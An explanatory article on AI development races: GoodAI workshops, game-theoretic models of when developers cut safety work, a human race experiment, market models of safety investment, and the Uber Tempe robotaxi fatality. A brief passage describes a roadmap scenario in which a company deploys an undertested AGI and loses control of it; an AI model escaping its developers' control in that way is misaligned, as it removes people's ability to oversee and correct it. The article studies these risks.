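# Good and bad outcomes of competition among narrow AI developers before artificial general intelligence

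## What a race among narrow AI developers is

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that a company builds and sells for one task or field, such as driving a taxi, reading medical scans or choosing the next video in a feed. Even a chess program that no human can beat is narrow, because it only plays chess. Several companies usually work on the same task at once. Their competition is a race when releasing a product earlier than rivals in itself brings a company customers, data or staff. A race can give the public better and cheaper products sooner, but it can also tempt a company to skip or shorten the work that keeps its product from hurting people.

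A general-purpose model, by contrast, can do many unrelated tasks. The same large language model, for example, can summarise a contract, write computer code and plan a holiday. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, so one system could do the work of both an accountant and a physicist as well as the people who now hold those jobs. Some definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines AGI as covering all or almost all cognitive tasks and calls it hypothetical.

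Some people in the industry no longer think AGI is hypothetical. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributes part of the confusion to mixing up how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but does nothing else, whereas the first large language models could already do many kinds of task, though they were barely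 articulate.

Researchers also dispute where narrow systems end and general-purpose models begin. This dispute affects the history of narrow AI, whereas the one about AGI does not. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of biological molecules, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to other jobs, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein. Someone who classifies the program by its purpose would call it narrow, because all those jobs are within molecular biology.

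General models are also starting to do the work of narrow ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes language models that design new protein shapes using only reasoning and code, work that used to need specialised software. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in the journal *Nature*. Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and pick the candidates for those tests, and OpenAI's models lagged well behind specialised tools at predicting three-dimensional structure. A company with a narrow product may therefore now compete with a general model whose makers were not aiming at its field in particular. Classifying systems by what their makers build and sell them for still works for most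 products, and a system's classification does not change each time somebody finds a new use for it.

### Where the question comes from

GoodAI, a Prague company that researches general AI, founded a separate organization, the AI Roadmap Institute, and in 2017 the two held workshops on how to avoid a dangerous race. The first, in Prague on 29 May, had six participants and dealt mainly with AGI. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) describes the worry that the first general system might improve too quickly for anyone to catch up, that its developer would then win outright, and that slow, tedious safety work would therefore stop being a priority. The paper also notes in passing that competition was already extreme among companies with narrow AI technology and that it affected where researchers went to work.

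The second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October, paid more attention to narrow AI. Its 14 participants included academics, company researchers and the science journalist Musser. In their report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership assumed that in 2017 companies were racing toward "incrementally more capable narrow AI", competing for talent without any one of them winning everything. They thought ordinary progress in narrow AI was unlikely to give anyone a large enough advantage to do that. They expected a widely recognised winner-takes-all race to come later, possibly in 15 years, over an AGI able to improve itself.

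They also listed alternatives to their own assumptions. One was that there were many races in 2017, each for the lead in a different type of narrow AI and each with its own risks. This seems to describe the commercial field better. A maker of scan-reading software loses little when a robotaxi company pulls ahead, except perhaps some engineers. Under this assumption, one company could also come to dominate a single field even if no company dominates AI as a whole.

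The Tokyo participants also asked whether a race is a bad thing. Some argued that competition is natural, makes people focus and helps the best solutions win out, so it might be better to guide a race than to avoid it. Developers who compromise too much could end up with something too diluted to matter, which none of them wanted, and alarm in the media could bring needlessly strict regulation. Others feared that developers would neglect safety procedures or break agreements with one another to put their systems to use sooner, and that only a select few would share in the benefits. Good intentions are little protection against haste, since developers may also hurry in order to help humanity.

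Rosa and colleagues list these points without evidence for either side, and the two sides may be right about different races. Much depends on what a given market rewards. Competition that favors the best solutions will also favor safe ones if customers can see which product is safer and care about it, but not if they can see only which product came out first.

The same report sketches three paths that AI might take:

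- On the narrow path, companies race to build the most powerful system for each task, and progress says nothing about how close AGI is.
- On the "Swiss Army knife" path, generality comes from putting many narrow expert components together. Each company controls its own blade, so to speak, and power stays more evenly spread.
- On the transformative path, an AGI changes society quickly and its owner probably takes everything.

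Other writers of the time made a similar distinction between narrow races and a race to AGI. For Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, narrow races were mainly between armed forces competing over autonomous weapons, though they also expected the advantage of being first to lead some companies to compromise on safety.

The Prague report included charts of possible futures, and GoodAI returned to this method the year after the workshops in *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018). The paper follows an imaginary company through three scenarios. In the first, the company deploys an AGI before testing it properly and loses control of it. In the second, developers take safety seriously, either together or each in secret. The third is a gradual transition from narrow AI to AGI, during which power shifts slowly and a safety consortium for narrow applications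 may form. GoodAI hoped such a consortium would let companies learn to trust one another before building AGI. The Prague participants had already suggested starting with low-stakes projects, such as developing talent jointly.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, including high trust and small losses for a company whose partners fail to do their part. Low-stakes projects keep those losses small and might build trust. But the roadmap notes that companies that pursue only AGI, and never develop a narrow product, might stay outside the consortium. The later history of general models would show whether any early cooperation carried over.

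### Why speed pays and safety may not

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, list several advantages of being first to develop a technology: patents and secrets, users who would find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. Later entrants have advantages too, because they can borrow from the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. Some economists argue that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and Askell and colleagues accept that their warning about competition applies only where being first is at least moderately valuable.

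In the most extreme kind of race, the winner takes everything. When two people want the same flat, for example, the first to sign the lease gets it and the other gets nothing. Most product markets are less extreme and may have no finishing line, since a company can race simply to stay ahead of the others. The gap between companies matters in such a race, because a leader far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind.

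An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase, as well as the driver who chose the car.

For example, suppose a better brake part costs $100 a car and on average prevents $60 of harm to people inside the car and $80 of harm to people outside it. The part is worth fitting, because it prevents $140 of harm for $100. But a buyer who considers only the people inside her car will pay at most $60 extra for it. The company would lose at least $40 on each car, so it leaves the part out.

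Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can close the gap. A shop that must compensate customers who slip on a wet floor buys a mop and a warning sign. If the carmaker must pay for injuries to pedestrians, the brake part saves it $80 in expected damages and lets it charge $60 more for the car, so it is now $40 better off after paying for the part.

This assumes that the buyer can tell a car with the part from one without it, and often she can't. An airline passenger can't inspect the software that helps fly the plane. Buyers of complex AI systems face a similar difficulty, made worse because even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network (the kind of trained program behind most modern AI) decides as it does. People who can't recognise the safer product will not pay more for it. In the example, the company would no longer get the extra $60, and the $80 of avoided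 damages alone doesn't cover a part that costs $100. Fitting the part would then pay only if the company were also liable to its own customers.

A race makes delay expensive. In the earlier example of the informed buyer and the liable carmaker, the carmaker gains $40 a car by fitting the part. If the extra work delays the launch, and the delay costs the company $50 of profit for each car it goes on to sell, the gain becomes a loss of $10. The company loses the full $50, though much of it is not a loss to society because a rival makes the sales instead.

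Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of market failure in AI. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. If companies keep responding by lowering their precautions a little further, the result is a race to the bottom. Liability law may not stop it, because a harm can be hard to trace to a design choice, and the model's developer shares responsibility with those who build an application on the model, deploy it and use it.

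The account concerns general-purpose AI and probably fits some narrow products better than others. A car crash has a time, a place and a victim, which gives a court a starting point, but if a video feed left a million people slightly worse off, hardly any of them could prove it.

### What competition can do for safety, and against it

The plainest benefits of competition are lower prices and faster progress, which can also improve safety. If a program catches tumours that doctors miss, every month of delay harms patients, and so does a price that small hospitals cannot afford. Rivals also have the skill and motive to find faults in one another's products, which helps buyers who could never run the tests themselves. Askell and colleagues expect a company that plans to deal with the same customers and regulators for years to take safety seriously, because an unsafe product can lead to lost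 sales, lawsuits and stricter rules. This reputational pressure works only if people find out about the failure and can tell which company was responsible.

The first harm is that developers take less care. Careful development means testing a system, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay a release or drop a project that fails. Each of these takes time or money that a rival may not spend. Safety can also make a product less attractive, as when a self-driving car has a lower top speed. Outsiders bear some of the resulting harm, for the reasons in the brake example. Competitors also duplicate effort. For example, five companies may each pay doctors to label the same kind of scan. Some of that work is wasted, though separate attempts sometimes reveal different mistakes.

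Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They say they don't believe this, but the assumption gives them a worst case. Many developers may well prefer a market in which everyone is careful, but fear being the only careful one. A formal model of races can show when that fear outweighs the preference.

For any particular race, then, there are five things to find out:

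- What did users gain, and what did people who never used the product gain?
- Who was harmed, and were they customers or outsiders?
- Who ended up leading the field? It may have been the first to arrive, a later entrant or an incumbent from a neighbouring business.
- What happened to safety investment, counting staff and delay as well as money?
- How strong is the evidence that competition was the cause?

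The last question is usually the hardest to answer. A company that shrinks its safety team a month after a rival's launch may have done so because it was running out of money. Better evidence would be a document or testimony in which managers name the rival as their reason, or a comparison with a similar company that faced less pressure at the time.

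## When cutting safety pays, in a model and in an experiment

A company that would prefer all developers to be careful may still skip safety work if it expects its rivals to. Whether it does depends on how much faster it can go without that work, how likely skipping it is to end badly, and how much the winner takes. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) puts these quantities into a model of a race to dominate one field of AI. It uses a model because there was little data on such races. The model leaves out most of what goes on inside a company, but it gives exact conditions under which a company gains by skipping safety work.

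### The rules of the race

In the basic version, two teams compete. The work takes W rounds at normal speed, and in each round a team works either safely or unsafely.

- A safe team moves one step per round and pays a cost, c, for its precautions.
- An unsafe team pays no such cost and moves s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, it finishes a 90-round job in 60 rounds.
- In every round the teams share a small income, b, from the products they already sell. The faster team gets the larger share.
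- The first team to finish wins a large prize, B. Teams that finish together split it.
- A team that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A team that is unsafe half of the time runs half of that risk.

A race counts as short when the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than the income from each round. In one of the paper's examples, a prize of 10,000 in a race of 100 rounds is worth 100 per round, while the income is 4 per round and the precautions cost 1. The income and the cost of precautions hardly affect the result, so calculations for a short race can ignore them.

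Han and colleagues divide a team's winnings by the number of rounds it needed, so winning the same prize sooner counts for more. With B/W, the prize per round at normal speed, as the unit, the payoffs are:

- Two safe teams finish together and split the prize. Each gets 1/2.
- Two unsafe teams also split it, but s times sooner, and each keeps its half only if it escapes a setback. Each expects (1 − p) × s/2.
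- If only one team is unsafe, it always arrives first. It expects (1 − p) × s, and the safe team gets nothing.

Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − p) × s/2. Doubling both sides and dividing by s gives 1/s > 1 − p, which is the same as

p > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, this means any risk above 0.33. Teams are not always careful when the risk is higher than that. The table shows what the team in each row can expect when s is 1.5 and p is 0.6.

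| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Against a careful rival, a team gets 0.6 by cutting corners and 0.5 by being careful. Against a rival that cuts corners, it gets 0.3 by doing the same and nothing by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each team does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and get 0.3 each, although they would get 0.5 each if both were careful.

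Real managers don't solve payoff tables, so Han and colleagues assume something less demanding. They imagine a population of 100 developers who race one another in pairs and sometimes copy a developer who is doing better. Safe play spreads if a single safe newcomer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than a single unsafe newcomer is to take over a safe one. In a large population this comes down to asking which way of working does better for a developer who meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. Adding up the two payoffs for each way of working, safe play wins when

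1/2 + 0 > (1 − p) × s + (1 − p) × s/2.

The right-hand side equals 3s(1 − p)/2, so the condition becomes 1/(3s) > 1 − p, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, safe play spreads only if the risk p exceeds 0.78. At p = 0.6, the payoffs in the table add up to 0.5 in the row for safe play and 0.9 in the row for unsafe play, so unsafe play spreads.

### Three zones

These two thresholds divide short races into three zones. For s = 1.5 they are:

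- the innovation zone, with p below 0.33, where unsafe play spreads and the teams also earn more that way;
- the dilemma zone, with p between 0.33 and 0.78, where unsafe play spreads although all the teams would earn more if all were safe;
- the compliance zone, with p above 0.78, where the risk is so high that safe play spreads without help.

Han and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring safety helps only in the dilemma zone. It changes nothing in the compliance zone and costs the teams money in the innovation zone. A regulator would therefore need to know roughly how risky the shortcuts are and how much time they save. If shortcuts tripled a team's speed, for instance, the dilemma zone would cover risks from 0.67 to 0.89.

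The dilemma zone also contains two different situations. Up to p = 0.67, a team does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, as in the table. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it does better by cutting corners only if its rival does too. At p = 0.7, for example, a team with a safe rival gets 0.5 by staying safe and 0.45 by cutting corners. Two companies that trusted each other could both stay safe there without a regulator, so the trust-building that GoodAI proposed might be enough. At p = 0.6, trust is not enough, because a team does better by cutting corners even when it is certain that its rival will stay safe.

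Teams may lack trust in one another even in the compliance zone. At p = 0.9, a team with an unsafe rival still has an expected payoff of 0.075 if it cuts corners and zero if it is careful. Safe play spreads in a large population because safe teams do so well against one another. But if a field has only two companies and both already cut corners, they could keep doing so.

The innovation zone is somewhat doubtful because it exists only when the payoffs reward finishing early. If companies cared about the size of the prize and not about when they won it, two unsafe teams would each expect (1 − p)/2, which is less than the 1/2 that two safe teams would each expect whenever the risk p is above zero. The innovation zone would then disappear, and the dilemma zone would cover risks from 0 to 0.67. Counting winnings per round makes sense when a company can go straight on to another race or when users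 gain a lot from having the product sooner, but it makes less sense in a field with only one prize.

Social welfare in the paper is also just the average payoff of the teams. At p = 0.2, two unsafe teams expect 0.6 each and two safe ones 0.5, so unsafe play looks better by 0.1 per team. If the setbacks harm people outside the race by more than that, the public would be better off with the safe teams. Han and colleagues consider setbacks that also hurt the rival, and find that the thresholds for a short race stay the same, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. But the model leaves out bystanders such as pedestrians, whom a setback could still harm.

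### More teams, longer races

The dilemma zone grows when there are more than two teams. Teams are still better off all playing safe when the risk is above 0.33, but with five teams, safe play spreads only when the risk is above 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners, and in a short race one unsafe team is enough to take the whole prize from the safe ones.

Retaliation doesn't help much either. Han and colleagues include developers who start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games. In a short race, though, a developer using it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so the prize is gone before retaliation can make a difference.

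In a long race, the prize is so distant that the income from each round decides the outcome. In the paper's example, the market is worth 4 per round and precautions cost a team 1. Two safe teams then make 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams make 2 each before allowing for setbacks. When an unsafe team meets a safe one, it makes 2.4 and the safe team makes 0.6. The unsafe team still gets a bigger share of the market, but the safe team makes a profit too. With these payoffs, the dilemma zone runs from 0.5 to about 0.64, which is much narrower than in the short race.

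Monitoring also begins to matter in longer races. In each round of the model, an unsafe team has some chance of being caught, and if caught it earns nothing for that round. In a short race this loss is small compared with the prize, and the chance of detection appears in neither threshold. To deter unsafe teams in a short race, a real regulator would have to threaten the prize itself, for example by keeping the product off the market.

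In a long race, inspections that catch unsafe teams half of the time make safe play spread at every level of risk. But when the risk, p, is below 0.33, the teams would jointly earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. This advice is reasonable where a setback hurts only the company that has it, but bad where a setback can hurt other people, as when a company tests cars on public roads.

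Copycats do well in long races because their retaliation has time to affect rivals. But their payoffs are somewhat overstated, because the formulas apply the risk of a setback only to teams that are always unsafe. A copycat that cuts corners in every round but the first therefore never has a setback.

In a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), the same four researchers let a safe team slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research. Doing so also slows the safe team somewhat. If the punishment is severe enough to bring both teams to a halt, safe play spreads throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment also suppresses risk-taking in the innovation zone, where it benefits the teams. Safe teams avoid this problem if they help one another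 go faster instead. Another way to avoid it, described in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), is to punish unsafe play only where there was a voluntary commitment to safety.

### What people did in a similar race

None of this shows how people behave when someone is about to overtake them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a version of the race for money. Of the 471 participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

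Each participant played a technology company competing against another participant. In every round, each chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The payments per round were the same as in the long race above: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who were level split them.

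A winner who had played unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half of the time faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected people in the 90% group to play safe more often than people in the 60% group. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. About 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups, and people's choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

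The rules may partly explain why a higher maximum made so little difference. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who is always safe against a rival who is also always safe shares the prize and earns 59 units in total. A player who makes a single unsafe move against the same rival wins outright, and expects about 103 units with a maximum of 60% and about 99 with a maximum of 90%. A few unsafe moves therefore had almost the same expected payoff in both groups, although constant unsafe play did not.

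The researchers added the 10% group later, after their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. People in it did play unsafe more often, in 64% of moves. (One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round.) The groups are not perfectly comparable, because they played months apart and about 69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

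The paper's main findings come from analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. The clearest is that a player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that means a 70% chance of playing unsafe. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, where it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057, where p here is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect).

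The evidence is weaker for the idea behind the paper's title, that falling behind matters. When both players had just been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were roughly a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In the estimates for players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were instead somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. This could simply be because people who like unsafe moves make more of them and so get ahead.

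Players who were behind also had a reason to play unsafe that companies lack. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher payment for unsafe moves without risk. A company that is behind can still cause accidents, for example if a car from the third-place carmaker hits someone.

Exploratory results like these can help researchers decide what to test next, but they can't confirm a hypothesis, because anyone who tries enough combinations of variables will find some that are statistically significant by chance. The effect of the rival's last move looks strong enough to justify a new preregistered experiment, but the effect of falling behind might not replicate. The results also don't show that one move caused the next, since every move depends on all the moves before it. A cleaner test would pair people with a computer-controlled rival that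 moves at random.

The experiment also can't show whether competition made people act less safely, because every player had a rival and the same prize to win, and there was no comparison group of people who worked alone or for a smaller prize. The players also had only twenty minutes and a few pounds at stake, while a company has lawyers, engineers and a reputation to think about.

### When safety pays for itself

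In the model, a safe team gains only a lower chance of ruin, but a real company may also win customers and avoid losing lawsuits. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made an unsafe drug very costly to the company that sells it. Drug companies still race, but they start from a level of safety that most people accept.

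The same thing can happen in the table above. Suppose that fines, lawsuits and lost customers reduce an unsafe team's payoff by 0.35 on average. Against a safe rival, a team then gets 0.25 by cutting corners and 0.5 by being careful. Against an unsafe rival, it loses 0.05 by cutting corners and gets zero by being careful. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the expected penalty were only 0.15, a team would still do better to cut corners against an unsafe rival, so it would stay safe only if it trusted the other team to do the same. A weak penalty can therefore be enough to keep a field safe when nobody cuts corners, but not enough to change one where everyone already does.

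In 2019, Askell and colleagues doubted that the penalties for AI companies were strong enough. Companies often can't measure how risky their systems are, so an overconfident one may take too few precautions while believing they are enough. Regulators who can't measure the risk may set rules that are too strict or too lax, and a company that dislikes the rules can move abroad. Lawsuits can't take more from a company than it owns, so they are a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. These concerns are weaker for narrow products whose failures are easy to count.

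They also note that the public doesn't always lose when companies are caught in a dilemma. In a price war, every company would prefer high prices, but each undercuts the others and customers pay less. Similarly, if customers or courts punish accidents, competition may lead companies to spend more on safety than they would like.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one supplier provides a large language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

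For example, an agency might be able to spend $100,000 on training its chatbot to be safer. Fewer accidents would lower its costs, so it could sell more trips, and its profit before paying for the training would rise by $150,000. The agency would gain $50,000 overall, so it would go ahead. But $80,000 of the $150,000 would come from its rivals' profits. The agencies as a group would gain only $70,000 for the $100,000 spent, so they would prefer that nobody do it. Each agency has the same incentive, so they would all invest more than is best for their joint profit, and their customers would get safer chatbots.

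The gap is larger when there are more firms and when their products are more alike. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's incentive to cut its accident costs is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's incentive, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can replace one product with another. With γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 for two firms and 2.33 for five.

But adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Each additional firm leaves the others with fewer sales, and a firm with fewer sales has less to gain from preventing accidents. In the model, each firm's own safety target falls as the number of firms grows, but the lower level that would suit the industry falls by more.

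The supplier has the opposite problem. Its safety training benefits every agency, but the supplier gets back only what it can obtain in bargaining. If training that costs $300,000 is worth $100,000 to each of five agencies, it creates $500,000 of value. If the supplier can raise its fees by only half of that, it gets back $250,000 and won't do the training. The agencies would pay more as a group, but each negotiates its own fee. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would raise investment, although too strict a standard could lead firms to do without the model or drive the supplier out of the market.

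Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and models only smaller errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, that become steadily rarer with more training data. The firms in the model pay for their own accidents, and none gains by launching first. In the race of Han and colleagues, a team that spends time on safety loses its lead. The two results don't contradict each other, and which one fits a product depends largely on who pays for its accidents and whether safety work delays its launch.

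### Who enters, and who gives up

Customers and regulators may also expect more from a famous company than from an unknown one. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) analyze how this affects a market in which an incumbent has far more data than any entrant. They study language models, but their reasoning also applies to other products that learn from data. They assume that safety and performance partly conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones.

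The incumbent has to train its model partly for safety, which limits its performance no matter how much data it has. An entrant under less scrutiny can train more for performance, so it can match the incumbent with a finite amount of data, even if the incumbent has an infinite amount. With a setting taken from research on language models, an entrant that has no safety constraint at first needs data in proportion to the incumbent's. Once the incumbent has enough data, a 16-fold increase in its data raises the entrant's requirement only about 8-fold, and eventually the requirement stops growing.

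This lowers a barrier to entry, which is good for competition, but the entrant gets in by being less safe. Holding both companies to similar safety standards quickly removes that advantage. In the same setting, with an incumbent that has unlimited data, halving the difference between the two standards multiplies the data an entrant needs by nearly 8, or by about 15 when the standards are already closer together. Regulators may therefore have to choose between having more competitors and holding them all to similar safety standards.

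The trade-off shrinks when safety and performance go together. A program that reads scans becomes safer largely by making fewer mistakes, so an entrant can't gain much by being careless about accuracy. Jagadeesan and colleagues also leave out the fixed cost of complying with rules, which can be a bigger burden for a small company. Han mentions the worry that heavy regulation could leave a market to a few large firms.

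Competition doesn't always speed up innovation either. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that as competition in an industry gets stronger, innovation first rises and then falls, in an upside-down U. Their working paper (2002) tested the idea on the American patents of British firms. Companies that are level with each other innovate more under strong competition, because pulling ahead lets them escape it. A company that is far behind innovates less, because catching up would only bring it level with a rival, and level companies earn little when competition is strong.

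These findings are about industry in general, and a patent count doesn't measure how carefully anyone tested the product. Players in the experiment had to stay in the race to get paid, and some may have taken more risks to catch up. Still, the findings suggest that a company that falls behind may instead spend less on the product or leave the field.

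## Robotaxis and the cost of visible accidents

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009, and the project later became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and still leads the field. Uber and Cruise both tried to catch up, and each left the business some time after one of its cars hit a pedestrian. Investigators documented the two accidents in unusual detail, and their records can be checked for signs that competition affected what the companies did beforehand.

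### A race that Uber was losing

Uber and Google began as partners. In 2013 Google was negotiating a large investment in Uber. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, later testified at a trial that the plan was for Google's cars to carry Uber's customers one day. In 2014 he heard rumours that Google meant to start its own ride service. Internal Google documents from the trial included plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025, according to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*. In 2015 Kalanick hired robotics engineers from Carnegie Mellon University to build self-driving cars for Uber.

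Their progress disappointed him, and he began talking to Anthony Levandowski, a well-known engineer on Google's project. Levandowski left Google in January 2016 and founded Otto, which Uber bought a few months later for $680 million. Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken eight trade secrets. Uber denied using any of Google's technology.

The February 2018 trial made public some of the messages between Levandowski and Kalanick. Two weeks after leaving Google, Levandowski wrote to Kalanick that he saw this as a race they needed to win and that "second place is first looser" [sic], as Quartz reported. Kalanick agreed. In a later message, Levandowski mentioned a strategy "to take all the shortcuts we can find". Levine and Somerville, reporters who covered the trial, wrote that Kalanick thought Uber's survival depended on self-driving cars and was annoyed to be behind Waymo. The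 companies settled before the jury reached a verdict, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million (Lashinsky, 2018, *What's Most Stunning About Uber's Settlement With Waymo*).

The messages are very direct evidence that managers thought they were in a race, but weaker evidence about safety. Levandowski did not write which shortcuts he meant, and he may have meant ways to get technology faster, which is what the lawsuit was about. Uber also fired him in May 2017, and Kalanick stepped down a month later, so neither was running the project that autumn, when Uber halved the crews of its test cars.

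### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, five weeks after the settlement, one of those test cars killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving.

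The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected the woman. The software classified her as a vehicle that was not in the car's path.
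- Between 5.2 and 2.7 seconds, the classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". The software predicted either that the object would stay where it was or that it would travel along the next lane.
- At 2.6 seconds, the classification changed to "bicycle", still outside the car's path.
- At 1.5 seconds, it went back to "other". The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it.
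- At 1.2 seconds, it was "bicycle" again, this time directly ahead. Steering around it was no longer possible, and the software began a one-second pause before any emergency braking.
- At 0.2 seconds, the pause ended. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator turned the wheel. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no known direction. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had already been tracking her as a pedestrian for a while. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they had met jaywalkers.

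Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it left the operator to brake hard so that the car would hit the person more slowly.

The Volvo came from the factory with emergency braking that can detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, later recreated the situation with a dummy and an ordinary Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

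This left only the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, with a tablet that made note-taking simpler. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. A camera filmed the operators, and managers rarely watched the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones, and dismissed nine of them. During the same period, Uber removed the second person, who was the most likely to notice an operator looking at a phone.

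The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was safety management, which would have included asking whether testing on public roads was safe. Fox, in *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, part of the same investigation, adds that the division did have a technical team for system safety.

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention competition in its findings or its statement of probable cause.

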